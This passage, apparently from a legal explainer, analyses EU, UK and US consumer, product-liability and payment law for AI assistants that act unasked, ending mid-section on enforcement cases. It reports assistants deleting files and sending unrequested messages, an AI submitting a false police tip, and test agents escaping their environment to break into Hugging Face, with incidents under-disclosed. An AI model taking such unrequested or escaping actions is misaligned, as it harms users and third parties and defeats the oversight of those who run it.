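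Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions. Traders would have 12 months to comply after the Act enters into force, which is short for redesigning so many websites and apps, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The introduction to the statements by Busch and colleagues cites a timetable under which the Act would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest. Present law will almost certainly still govern purchases that AI assistants make for European consumers in 2027.

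## Unrequested actions that are not purchases

In case D, the assistant sends a letter that the user only wanted drafted and deletes a folder. There is no order to cancel, and even the proposed Digital Fairness Act would not require the assistant to ask first. The user therefore has to claim against the provider, either for a defective service or for damage the service caused, and the provider will probably try to limit both claims in its terms.

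### When an assistant is defective

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770*, usually called the Digital Content Directive, gives consumers remedies when a digital service lacks conformity, meaning it does not meet the contract's terms or certain minimum standards. Digital services include those that let consumers create, process, store or access data, so an assistant that drafts letters and manages files should qualify.

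The subjective test of conformity compares the service with what the parties agreed. The service must match its description, have the functions promised in the contract, and suit any particular purpose that the consumer mentioned beforehand and the provider accepted. If the contract describes an assistant that asks before sending an email, one that sends an email without asking fails this test.

The objective test applies even if the contract promises very little. The service must be fit for the normal uses of services of its type. It must also have the qualities, including security, that are normal for such services and that a consumer may reasonably expect, taking account of the provider's advertising. For example, a consumer who asks an assistant to draft a letter may reasonably expect it not to delete their photographs.

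A provider could argue that occasionally deleting the wrong file is normal because every assistant does it. The wording of the legal standard partly supports this, since it requires only qualities that are both normal and reasonably expected. But a court would be reluctant to let an industry lower the standard by being uniformly careless. The argument is better suited to small errors, such as a badly formatted letter.

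General warnings don't help the provider much. A service may fall below the objective standard only if the provider specifically told the consumer which characteristic falls short, and the consumer "expressly and separately accepted" this when making the contract. A sentence in the terms about possible mistakes doesn't meet these requirements, because it doesn't identify a particular characteristic and the consumer accepts it along with all the other terms. A screen that read "this assistant may delete your files without asking" might be enough, though it would deter many customers.

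The rules on proof also favour the user. If a defect appears while a subscription is running, the provider has to prove that the service conformed. In case D this puts the burden on the company that probably has the records of what the assistant did. The user must cooperate, within reason, in finding out whether their own computer caused the problem.

### Repair, price reduction and termination

The consumer must normally let the provider repair the service first, free of charge and within a reasonable time. If repair is impossible or disproportionately expensive, or if the provider refuses or fails to do it, the consumer can choose between a price reduction and ending the contract. The consumer can skip the repair stage if the defect is serious enough, and deleting family photographs probably qualifies. A paying consumer can't end the contract over a minor defect, but the provider must prove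 that it is minor.

These remedies are small compared with the loss. If the subscription costs €20 a month and the defect halved the assistant's value for three months, the price reduction would be €30. A user who ended the contract would get back €60 for those three months, plus anything paid in advance.

Repair may not bring back the photographs either, because the provider's duty is to repair the service. If the folder was on the user's laptop, the provider could comply by fixing the assistant. If the provider also stored the folder, the user could argue that the storage service does not conform until the folder is restored.

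The directive leaves compensation to national law. In Germany, a consumer can claim damages for a defective digital product unless the provider shows that it was not at fault. The consumer could claim for the letter as well as the folder, for example if the landlord withdrew an offer of a rent reduction after reading an angry draft. A provider that had tested its assistant thoroughly might escape liability, but one that let a drafting tool send letters without any check would struggle to show that it had been careful.

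### Assistants that cost no money

The Digital Content Directive also covers consumers who provide personal data instead of paying, unless the provider uses the data only to supply the service or to meet legal duties. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which apply in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, let OpenAI use users' content to develop and improve its services. This use goes beyond supplying the service, so a free ChatGPT account should normally be covered in the EU.

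OpenAI users who opt out of having their content train its models probably keep the directive's protection, because the terms still let OpenAI use that content for other kinds of development. Users of a more privacy-friendly provider might not have that protection, since a provider that uses their data only to run the assistant receives no payment in the directive's sense.

A user of a free service can demand repair, or end the contract even over a minor defect, but cannot get a price reduction because they paid nothing. Ending the contract does little for someone who has lost a folder, so national rules on compensation matter even more to free users than to paying ones.

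### Changes to a running service

Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive applies when a provider changes an assistant supplied as a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it in conformity with the contract. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, the change must not cost the consumer anything extra, and the provider must explain it clearly.

If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the consumer can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. The provider must notify the consumer of such a change reasonably in advance, in a form they can keep. The consumer has no right to end the contract under Article 19 if the provider lets them keep the unchanged service at no extra cost.

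In case C, the extra €3 at renewal seems to break the rule against additional cost. The provider would answer that renewal creates a new contract, to which Article 19 does not apply. This argument is convincing if the subscription ends and the user has to sign up again, but less so if it renews automatically. The provider could also call the €3 an ordinary price rise, but not convincingly if it still sells the old version at €10.

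Article 19 doesn't specify what happens if a provider makes a change it was not allowed to make. The user could argue that the old contract continues at €10. The right to leave is less useful in case C, because an assistant that the user can ignore hardly makes the product worse.

The article could also apply to an earlier stage of case D. Suppose the user subscribed to a tool that could only draft text, and an update then allowed it to send emails and delete files. The provider would call this an improvement. The user could reply that a drafting tool they have to watch is worse than one they can leave alone, which seems fair if the new powers are on by default. OpenAI's terms list several reasons for changes. One covers changes made "in the usual course of developing our Services", which is so broad that a court might not accept it as a valid reason.

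### The British rules

The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 applies different standards to digital content and services. Digital content that a consumer has paid for must be of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described, and the seller is liable for defects even if it was careful. A service provider must use reasonable care and skill. It is unclear which standard applies to an assistant that runs partly as an app and partly on the provider's computers. The digital content standard would be better for the user in case D, because a provider that had tested its assistant properly might meet the services standard despite the deletion.

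Section 46 of the Act applies fairly well to the deleted folder. If digital content damages a consumer's device or other digital content, and reasonable care would have prevented that kind of damage, the trader must repair the damage or pay compensation. The section also covers free content, as long as there is a contract. A provider might object that the user's own photographs are not digital content, because the Act defines it as data "produced and supplied in digital form" and nobody supplied the photographs to the user. That reading would be harsh, since the section is about damage to people's files, and a court could avoid it by treating the deletion as damage to the device.

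### Deleted files under the new product liability rules

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by unsafe products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly extends it to software, including software that runs in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. If the defect is in a model that another company made, that company and the provider can each be liable for the whole loss.

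A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The recitals cover unrequested actions almost directly, since a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. They also provide that a list of warnings doesn't make an unsafe product safe. The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. That would be hard for a provider of assistants, since the industry already knows that assistants sometimes exceed their instructions.

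The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the provider to disclose evidence, such as a log of the assistant's actions, and must presume a defect if the provider fails to do so. It must also presume one if an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage. Deleting a folder while drafting a letter looks like an obvious malfunction, unless the provider can show that the user asked the assistant to tidy up files.

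Compensation covers only injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. For data, it includes the cost of restoration. Purely financial loss does not count, which excludes the eggs in case A and the €20 subscription in case B. The following hypothetical figures show what this means in case D:

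| Loss | Amount | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist recovers 1,800 photographs from the drive | €450 | Yes |
| Scanning 200 old prints again | €100 | Yes |
| 400 photographs that nobody can restore | No market price | Only if national law compensates such losses |
| Recovering invoices from the user's small business | €150 | No, professional data |
| Landlord withdraws a rent reduction of €40 a month for a year | €480 | No, purely financial loss |

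The user's losses that can be expressed in money total €1,180, of which the user can recover €550. If a court found the user one-fifth to blame for not keeping a backup, the award would fall to €440. If the user could restore the files from a free backup, there would be no loss to compensate. The old EU rules made victims bear the first €500 of property damage, so the user would have recovered at most €50, even if a court had treated the files as property.

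The rule on professional data is stricter than the rule on property, since a laptop used for both work and private life is covered but files used for both are not. If the user had put some of the photographs on their business's website, the provider could refuse to pay for those. The legislature chose the stricter rule to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits, but many people will find it hard to separate purely private files from the rest after an assistant has deleted them.

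The directive applies only to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made the start date a day earlier, because the original wording left products launched on 9 December under neither the old law nor the new one. Operator, which Fowler was using in February 2025, was released too early to be covered. But a later update can bring an existing assistant under the new rules if it changes the software substantially. An update that gave an older chatbot the ability to delete files would probably qualify, since it would create a new hazard.

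Users also depend on their own country's legislation. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Five days before the deadline, *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Until parliament passes one, Austrians can't normally use the new rules against a provider.

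### What providers' terms say about actions

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective from 8 October 2025, has a clause written for assistants that makes the user responsible for "all Actions", defined as things the service does on the user's behalf, such as manipulating software. This version appears to be for users outside the EEA and the UK. Anthropic's UK terms of May 2025, since replaced, contained the same clause, but Anthropic accepted more liability under them.

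| Terms | Responsibility for what the assistant does | Liability for the user's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025 | User responsible for "all Actions" | Service provided "as is"; total capped at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, UK, May 2025 | User responsible for "all Actions" | Foreseeable loss from Anthropic's breach or negligence; statutory rights unaffected |
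| OpenAI, Europe | No specific clause; user responsible for activities under the account | Loss that OpenAI causes by breaking the terms or that was reasonably foreseeable |

OpenAI's European terms are more favorable to the user in case D. OpenAI promises reasonable skill and care, and sets no cap on its liability for private use. It is foreseeable that an assistant with access to a user's files could destroy some of them by mistake. OpenAI's additional terms for particular features may change this. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes one that makes users "solely responsible for the actions you take using Apps". The user could answer that the assistant, not the user, took the action of deleting the folder.

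The Loyal Agents project surveyed the terms of four consumer AI products, including Claude, ChatGPT and one of Google's. None of the providers accepted defined duties of loyalty or care towards users when their products act for them, and paying for a subscription made little difference. Similarly, ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause.

In the EU, terms like these are subject to the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, under which a standard term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. In *Aziz* (2013), a case about a Spanish mortgage, the Court of Justice suggested asking whether a trader dealing fairly could assume the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations.

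A clause making users responsible for "all Actions" is reasonable for actions they request. A person who tells an assistant to send 10,000 spam emails shouldn't be able to blame the software. The clause is much less reasonable when the assistant acts on a folder the user never mentioned. No sensible consumer would negotiate a contract that made them responsible when the provider's software ignored their instructions. A court would therefore probably interpret the clause to exclude unrequested actions, or find it unfair if it covered them.

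In a dispute with one consumer, a court must give an ambiguous term the meaning that favours the consumer, so the clause might survive in a narrower form. That rule doesn't apply when a consumer organisation challenges standard terms, and the court can then judge the clause by its harshest plausible meaning. If the clause is unfair, the court must normally remove it rather than rewrite it. A provider whose clause is too broad may therefore lose protection even for the spammer's emails, so "all actions you request" would be safer wording.

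A term that excludes the Digital Content Directive's remedies does not bind the consumer, so an "as is" clause can't remove the duty to supply a conforming assistant. For someone paying €20 a month, Anthropic's formula would cap compensation at about €120, against a recoverable loss of €550 in the example. The cap couldn't limit the product liability claim, because the 2024 directive forbids contractual limits. In a claim for damages under national contract law, it would have to pass the fairness test. A low cap on compensation for poor performance resembles one of the Unfair Contract Terms Directive's examples of terms that may be unfair. In the UK, as CMS points out, even a partial limit on a provider's liability must be fair and transparent.

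Anthropic's terms also advise users not to rely on actions without independently confirming that they are accurate. This is good advice for a summary, which a user can check before using, but a user can check a deletion only after the folder is gone. The advice works for actions only if the assistant waits for confirmation before it acts.

American users have weaker protection against such terms. US courts generally uphold conspicuous disclaimers in consumer contracts unless the terms are unconscionable or a state statute forbids them. Anthropic prints its disclaimers in capital letters "to make sure that you see it".

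### Harm to people who do not use the assistant

An assistant that sends messages can also harm people who have never agreed to any terms of service. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, as Fortune and The Business Times reported. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

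Consumer law had almost no role in that incident. Anthropic was using its own software, so no customer had received a defective service, and a police department is not a consumer. Consumer law would have only a slightly larger role if a private user's assistant had sent the tip and accused a neighbour. The neighbour has no contract with the provider, so the rules on conformity and unfair terms don't apply. The law on unfair commercial practices doesn't fit either, because the neighbour made no decision as a consumer.

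Anyone who suffers a kind of damage covered by product liability law can claim, whether or not they bought the product. If the police broke down the neighbour's door, the neighbour could try to claim the cost of a new one from the provider. The directive doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability when someone else's act contributed to the damage, though a court might still decide that the police decision to search was the real cause.

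A false accusation more often harms people's reputations or loses them their jobs, and the directive produces odd results in these cases. A neighbour who becomes clinically depressed and can't work may claim lost wages, because they result from a medically recognised injury. If the neighbour is instead dismissed because their employer believes the accusation, they may lose the same wages but can't claim them under the directive, because the loss is purely financial.

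The provider could also argue that the harm came from information, which the directive does not treat as a product. The Court of Justice took this approach under the old rules in *Krone* (2021), where an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The neighbour would have to argue that the assistant was defective because it sent the tip at all, which is a reasonable argument since nobody asked it to contact the police.

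The neighbour would more naturally sue for defamation, breach of data protection law or negligence. A claim against the user is weak if the user asked only for a draft and had no reason to expect the assistant to send anything. To succeed against the provider, the neighbour may have to prove that it designed or tested the software carelessly. If the provider were Anthropic and it lost, it could try to recover the money from the user, because its terms of October 2025 require users to indemnify it for losses arising from the assistant's actions. A European court would probably find such a clause unfair to a consumer who had not requested the action.

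In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault-based claims like the neighbour's, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and argues for a renewed European approach in the interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament's centrist groups disagree about whether to bring such rules back.

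## Complaints, refunds and enforcement cases

A consumer can ask several organisations to return the $31.43 from case A. For a sum that small, the quickest route is usually better than the one with the strongest legal argument. The limits in the table below are for the United States unless another place is listed.

| Where to ask | Time limit | Cost | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Minutes for a cancellation, then the shop's own policy | None | A refund only as a favour once someone has packed the eggs |
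| Provider | Years for a legal claim | None for a complaint | A fair chance of a goodwill refund |
| Credit card issuer | 60 days after it sends the statement | None | Uncertain, and doubtful if the shop contests it |
| Card issuer in the EU or UK | Without undue delay, and at most 13 months | None | Uncertain |
| UK Financial Ombudsman Service | Six months after the bank's final answer | None | A decision about the bank only |
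| Regulator | Usually none | None | No individual refund |
| Small claims court in California | Two to four years for most contract claims | $30 to file, which a winner can recover | A possible win against the provider |

### The merchant and the provider

Fowler learned of the order within minutes from a card alert. Delivery platforms generally let a customer cancel until somebody starts collecting the groceries, but Operator had paid a $3 priority fee, which leaves less time to cancel. Once collection starts, the consumer depends mostly on the shop's goodwill. Many shops would refund $31.43 to keep a regular customer. Explaining that an AI assistant placed the order is honest and may help, unless the shop's terms forbid assistants.

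The provider is the better target for a complaint because its software made the mistake. The consumer should send it the original instruction, the record of what the assistant did and the receipt. OpenAI admitted to The Washington Post that Operator had made an error in buying the eggs, but an ordinary user would have to get a similar admission from customer support. Operator was then available only to subscribers paying $200 a month, so a refund would have cost OpenAI little compared with losing a subscriber.

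If OpenAI refused, its American terms at the time limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the past year's fees, which would be enough to cover a claim over eggs. The terms also required 60 days of informal negotiation, then private arbitration for anyone who had not opted out, although a user could go to a small claims court instead. They ruled out class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many.

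If neither the shop nor the provider pays, many people will turn to the card company.

### Disputing the payment in the United States

American law has separate rules for debit and credit cards. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a bank account. It limits the customer's losses from an unauthorised transfer, which has to meet three conditions:

- A person other than the consumer initiated the transfer.
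- That person had no actual authority to do so.
- The consumer received no benefit from it.

The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer "furnished" the access device (a card, code or other means of access to the account). This exclusion ends once the consumer has told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. The definition also excludes transfers by the bank and transfers made with fraudulent intent by the consumer.

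If Fowler had paid by debit card, the second condition would have been the easiest to meet, since a request to search for eggs gives no authority to buy them. The first, that someone other than the consumer initiated the transfer, is harder. If the assistant is only a tool, the bank can say that the consumer initiated the transfer. The consumer would have to answer that OpenAI, a legal person, initiated it through its software. The consumer must also have received no benefit. The eggs did arrive, and a consumer who refuses the delivery is in a better position than one who eats the eggs.

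Two lawyers at the American firm Ballard Spahr write in Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* that Regulation E offers "no clear framework" for an agent that exceeds or misinterprets its instructions. The regulation doesn't mention such software, but its official interpretation covers a relative or co-worker who receives a card with permission to make some transfers and then makes others. The consumer is fully liable for those other transfers too, until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. If a court applied this rule to AI assistants, the framework would be clear enough but unfavorable to consumers.

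Fowler could argue that the comparison does not apply because Operator received the password to a grocery account, not a card number or a bank code. It is uncertain whether a shop password counts as a means of access to the linked bank account. A consumer who types a debit card number into the assistant's own payment settings could not make this argument.

Fowler's grocery accounts stored credit cards, which Regulation Z covers. The regulation caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, and the card networks usually waive that too. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A saved card and a working login may create apparent authority, as they may for the contract of sale.

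American courts have been strict with people who lend out their cards. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder in Alabama let a business associate charge up to $500 to his card, and the associate charged about $5,300. The court held that the statutory cap did not apply, because the cardholder had voluntarily let the associate use the card. A consumer in case E, who allowed €60 and paid €75, is in much the same position. Fowler has a somewhat stronger argument, having not given Operator permission to pay for anything.

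Regulation Z also lets a cardholder dispute a charge for goods they did not accept, so refusing the eggs at the door would help here too. The cardholder can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, which may take up to 90 days. Another rule lets cardholders raise complaints about a shop against the card issuer, but generally only for purchases over $50, so the eggs were too cheap to qualify.

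Most of these disputes become chargebacks, in which the card company takes the money back from the merchant under the card network's rules. The merchant can contest this, for example with records of earlier orders that the same customer paid for without complaint. Total Retail's contributors expect more chargebacks that merchants can't contest effectively, and think some shops will block purchases by agents. Blocking would suit consumers who never wanted an assistant to buy anything, but would inconvenience those who do.

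A card issuer's dispute form may have no option for a purchase that an AI assistant made without being asked. Ticking "I do not recognise this purchase" might bring a faster refund, but it would be untrue, and the issuer would probably cancel the card. It's better for consumers to describe what happened and attach the instructions they gave the assistant.

### European payment rules

In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive (2015/2366) still governs card payments. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. Otherwise, the bank must refund it by the end of the next business day, unless the bank has reason to suspect the payer of fraud and reports this to the authorities. The bank also has to prove that the payment was authorised, and a record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough.

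The directive looks better for Fowler than the American rules. It has no general exclusion for people who gave someone access, and no test of whether the consumer received a benefit. But customers must take reasonable steps to protect their security details, and a customer who fails to do so deliberately or through gross negligence can bear the whole loss.

Banks must normally require strong customer authentication, which means two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a fingerprint. They may skip it for some low-risk payments and for online payments of up to €30. If the bank does not require strong authentication and the payment is unauthorised, the customer owes nothing unless they acted fraudulently.

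A European version of case A would therefore depend on whether the consumer consented to the payment. The consumer would argue that they had not agreed to it in any form. The bank would argue that it had agreed to accept orders from a logged-in shop account with a saved card, and that the consumer had given the assistant the login. Neither argument is obviously wrong. If the consumer had approved the payment with a fingerprint after a quick look at the screen, the bank would almost certainly win, even if the assistant had picked the wrong product.

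Payment law mostly distinguishes a customer who consents from a thief who uses the card without permission. An assistant with a card fits neither description, because the customer chose it and gave it access but may not have consented to the particular payment.

The directive's refund rule for payment initiation services could be a useful model for assistants. These services are licensed companies that send payment orders from a customer's bank account at the customer's request. If a payment through one of them turns out to be unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer first and can recover the money from the service if the service was responsible. An assistant that just uses the card saved in a shop account is not a payment initiation service, but a similar rule for assistants would spare consumers from having to seek a refund from the provider.

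Customers can also claim a refund for a payment that the merchant initiated, such as a hotel charging a guest's card after checkout, if they did not agree to an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. They have eight weeks to ask. This right doesn't cover the egg order, because that order contained an exact total.

The Court of Justice held in *Veracash* (2025) that a customer who notices a payment but doesn't report it promptly can lose the refund, even within the 13-month limit in the table. For lost, stolen or misused cards, the customer loses it only if the delay was deliberate or grossly negligent. In case B, a user who sees the first €20 charge and waits until after the summer to report it risks losing the refund.

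The European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in November 2025 on a regulation to replace most of these rules. One of its main changes protects customers who pay a fraudster posing as their bank. That protection would not cover an assistant that buys eggs by mistake, because the assistant isn't impersonating a bank.

### Card protection in the UK

The UK kept similar rules on unauthorised payments and adds a protection for credit cards. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes the card company jointly liable with the seller for misrepresentation or breach of contract if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The eggs and the shoes both cost too little to qualify. If an assistant books an unwanted £2,000 flight and the airline is ready to fly, section 75 doesn't help either, because the airline has broken no contract and the card company has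 no liability to share.

In *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, an article for the British consumer organisation Which?, Downes says it is unknown whether section 75 and chargeback apply to purchases within an AI platform. The doubt about section 75 seems greatest when the platform is an intermediary between the buyer and the shop, because a section 75 claim depends on a link between the card company and the seller. Chargeback depends on the card networks' rules rather than UK statute, and those rules typically allow about 120 days.

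Downes also explains that fully autonomous assistants are not readily available in Britain, largely because payment rules require "active consent" at the point of sale. This requirement protects consumers better than a refund would. But payments with a saved card, such as the one Operator used, may not need new approval.

### Ombudsmen and small claims courts

A British consumer whose bank refuses a refund can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, taking the law into account, and the decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. This flexibility is useful because unrequested actions by AI assistants fit the statutory definitions badly. However, the ombudsman only handles complaints about financial firms, so it could not order OpenAI or a grocer to pay.

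EU countries must make approved dispute bodies available for most consumer contracts. These bodies cost the consumer little or nothing and should normally decide within 90 days of receiving the complete file. In many sectors, however, the trader can decline to take part. The United States has no general equivalent.

The remaining option is court. California charges $30 to file a $31.43 claim, and the lowest fee in England and Wales is £35. Consumers who win get the fee back but aren't compensated for the day they spent on the case. The EU has a simplified procedure for cross-border claims of up to €5,000, which courts normally decide on written forms.

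Small cases sometimes succeed. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly said that a bereavement discount was available after travel. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded the passenger C$812, including interest and fees. The passenger had two advantages over a consumer in case A. The company that ran the chatbot had also sold the ticket, and the passenger had a screenshot of a specific false statement. Fowler would have needed to show that OpenAI broke its contract or was careless, although OpenAI's admission would have made that much easier.

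### Complaints under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act

Since August 2026, Article 85 of the AI Act has let anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it, even if they haven't suffered a loss. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but the article doesn't require it to open a case or reach a decision on the complaint.

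Article 53 of the Digital Services Act gives users a slightly stronger position by letting them complain to the Digital Services Coordinator in their own country. The coordinator must assess the complaint and, where appropriate, pass it to the coordinator where the company is based. The user and the company both have the right to be heard and to learn how the complaint is progressing. An organisation can also complain on users' behalf.

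Neither article entitles the consumer to compensation. Article 54 of the Digital Services Act allows users to seek compensation for a breach, but only in court under national law. The AI Act has no such provision. A complaint about the eggs would also have to identify a rule that OpenAI had broken, and neither Act contains an obvious one. Fowler's complaint might still be useful to an authority collecting evidence of a wider problem.

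### Collective claims

The EU's Representative Actions Directive (2020/1828) lets approved organisations sue on behalf of many consumers at once. They can ask a court to stop a practice and to order remedies such as compensation, repair, a price reduction or reimbursement. The directive covers breaches of many EU laws, including those on unfair practices, consumer rights, digital content and defective products. EU legislators later added the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. An organisation could therefore obtain money for a breach that an individual can only complain about.

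Member states decide whether consumers must opt in to an action or are included unless they opt out. Consumers who live in another country must always opt in to a claim for money. Individual consumers normally don't pay the costs if the organisation loses.

The main difficulty with assistants is that consumers' claims may differ too much. In Germany, an organisation must show that at least 50 consumers may be affected and that their claims are essentially similar. Case C easily meets that standard because every subscriber gets the same email and the same €3 increase. Claims over unrequested purchases vary more. One user may have asked only for a search, another may have given vague permission to restock the fridge, and a third may have approved the order and forgotten. An organisation would do better to challenge something common to all the claims, such as an advertisement promising that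 the assistant always asks first.

The losses also have to be large enough to justify the effort. At the earlier hypothetical rate of 10,000 unwanted orders a month, they would total nearly $3.8 million a year, which might support a case if the organisation could find the buyers.

Arbitration clauses are another obstacle to class actions in the United States. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on phones advertised as free, a claim slightly smaller than Fowler's $31.43. The Supreme Court enforced their agreement to arbitrate individually. Justice Breyer's dissent quoted an earlier judge's remark that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30".

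### Microsoft and the Copilot price increase

Public authorities can act when individual claims are too small to pursue. Their clearest action so far against a provider of AI assistants resembles case C. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in the Federal Court over Copilot, an AI assistant the company had added to its Microsoft 365 office software. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365*, the annual price rose from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan.

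Microsoft sent subscribers two emails and published a blog post. The regulator alleges that these messages presented only two options, paying more for the plan with Copilot or cancelling. A third option, called Classic, kept the old features at the old price, but subscribers could find it only by selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page. About 2.7 million people had automatic renewal switched on. If all of them had paid the higher price for a year, they would have paid an extra A$108 million to A$135 million in total, depending on how many had each plan.

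The regulator alleges false or misleading statements, so it needs to show only that the emails misled people about their choices. It does not need to show that Copilot was an unsolicited service, which would have led to a long argument about whether a new feature is a separate product. European lawyers with a case like C would be wise to argue on the same basis.

Microsoft apologised and offered refunds soon after the suit began, as iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* reports, but it is defending the case. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), by the Australian law firm Maddocks, describes the defence. Microsoft accepts that neither the emails nor the blog post mentioned Classic. It argues that delivering new features is "the essence of a subscription software model", and that Classic was a temporary offer to keep customers who were leaving. It also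 points out that the emails told subscribers how to manage or cancel their plans, and that a blog post in January 2025 did mention Classic.

The first argument explains why Microsoft added Copilot, but not why it didn't mention the cheaper plan, Classic. The second is better, since a shop that offers a discount to a departing customer needn't advertise it to everyone. But Classic was the product these customers already had. Maddocks likewise thinks Microsoft will struggle to persuade the court. By July 2026 the case had reached written pleadings, and the court had not ruled on liability. The regulator is asking for penalties and redress. The maximum penalty for each breach is A$50 million or three times the benefit, whichever is greater. If the court can't determine the benefit, it uses 30% of adjusted turnover over the breach period in place of three times the benefit.

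European authorities have since opened their own investigations. The Italian Competition Authority (2026), which also enforces consumer law, announced one in June. It is concerned that Microsoft gave customers fragmented information and moved them to the more expensive plan unless they withdrew. It suspects that the practice was misleading and possibly aggressive, because the method may have unduly restricted customers' freedom of choice. If the practice is found to be aggressive, consumers in case C would have an argument even where the provider had disclosed the new price.

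The CMA followed on 27 July with an investigation into whether messages sent before renewal misled customers about their options and the difference in cost, according to its case page, *Microsoft* (2026). The CMA was still gathering evidence and had promised an update by the end of 2026. It has made no finding against Microsoft.

### The Italian chatbot cases

Italy has used the law on unfair commercial practices against three chatbot companies: DeepSeek of China, Mistral of France and Scaleup, the Turkish operator of NOVA AI. The cases were about hallucinations, the false statements that AI models produce. According to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, the Italian authority objected that DeepSeek gave users too little information about this risk.

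The Italian Competition Authority (2026) closed all three cases with binding commitments, without finding that anyone had broken the law. The companies added permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window and clearer information before people sign up or pay. DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations, though the authority acknowledged that current technology can't prevent them entirely. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports that the companies had 120 days to comply or risk fines.

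Like the advice in Anthropic's terms, such a warning helps with text that users can check, but not with a purchase the assistant has already made. The procedure of accepting commitments is more promising than the warning itself, because an authority could use it to secure a confirmation step or refunds for unrequested purchases without first settling how the law on unfair practices applies to software that acts alone.

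### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The suit is the largest action against a company over what its AI agents did. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face says they accessed five customer datasets.

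The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and under public nuisance, the law against interfering with rights that a community shares. It alleges that OpenAI tested models in an environment they could escape from, despite knowing the models were dangerous, and misled users and the public about its safeguards. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press).

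The state wants court orders, restitution, OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. The suit is in its first weeks, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

These agents did things nobody had asked for, but they were experimental models in OpenAI's own tests, not assistants working for consumers. The complaint contrasts them with OpenAI's released models, which it says have safeguards that the company omits or removes during experiments. That passage would not much help a consumer whose assistant bought unwanted eggs. The deception theory is more useful because, if the state proves that OpenAI's general assurances about safety misled the public, a regulator could more easily challenge an assurance that an assistant always asks before it spends money.

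Private individuals can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law if they have lost money because of the violation. They can recover only money in which they have an ownership interest, and normally cannot get damages. In case A the $31.43 went to Instacart, so a buyer would struggle to recover it from OpenAI this way. The buyer would have a more realistic chance of recovering part of the subscription fee.

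The investigation also shows that officials can use their powers to obtain information that customers could not get by writing to support. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

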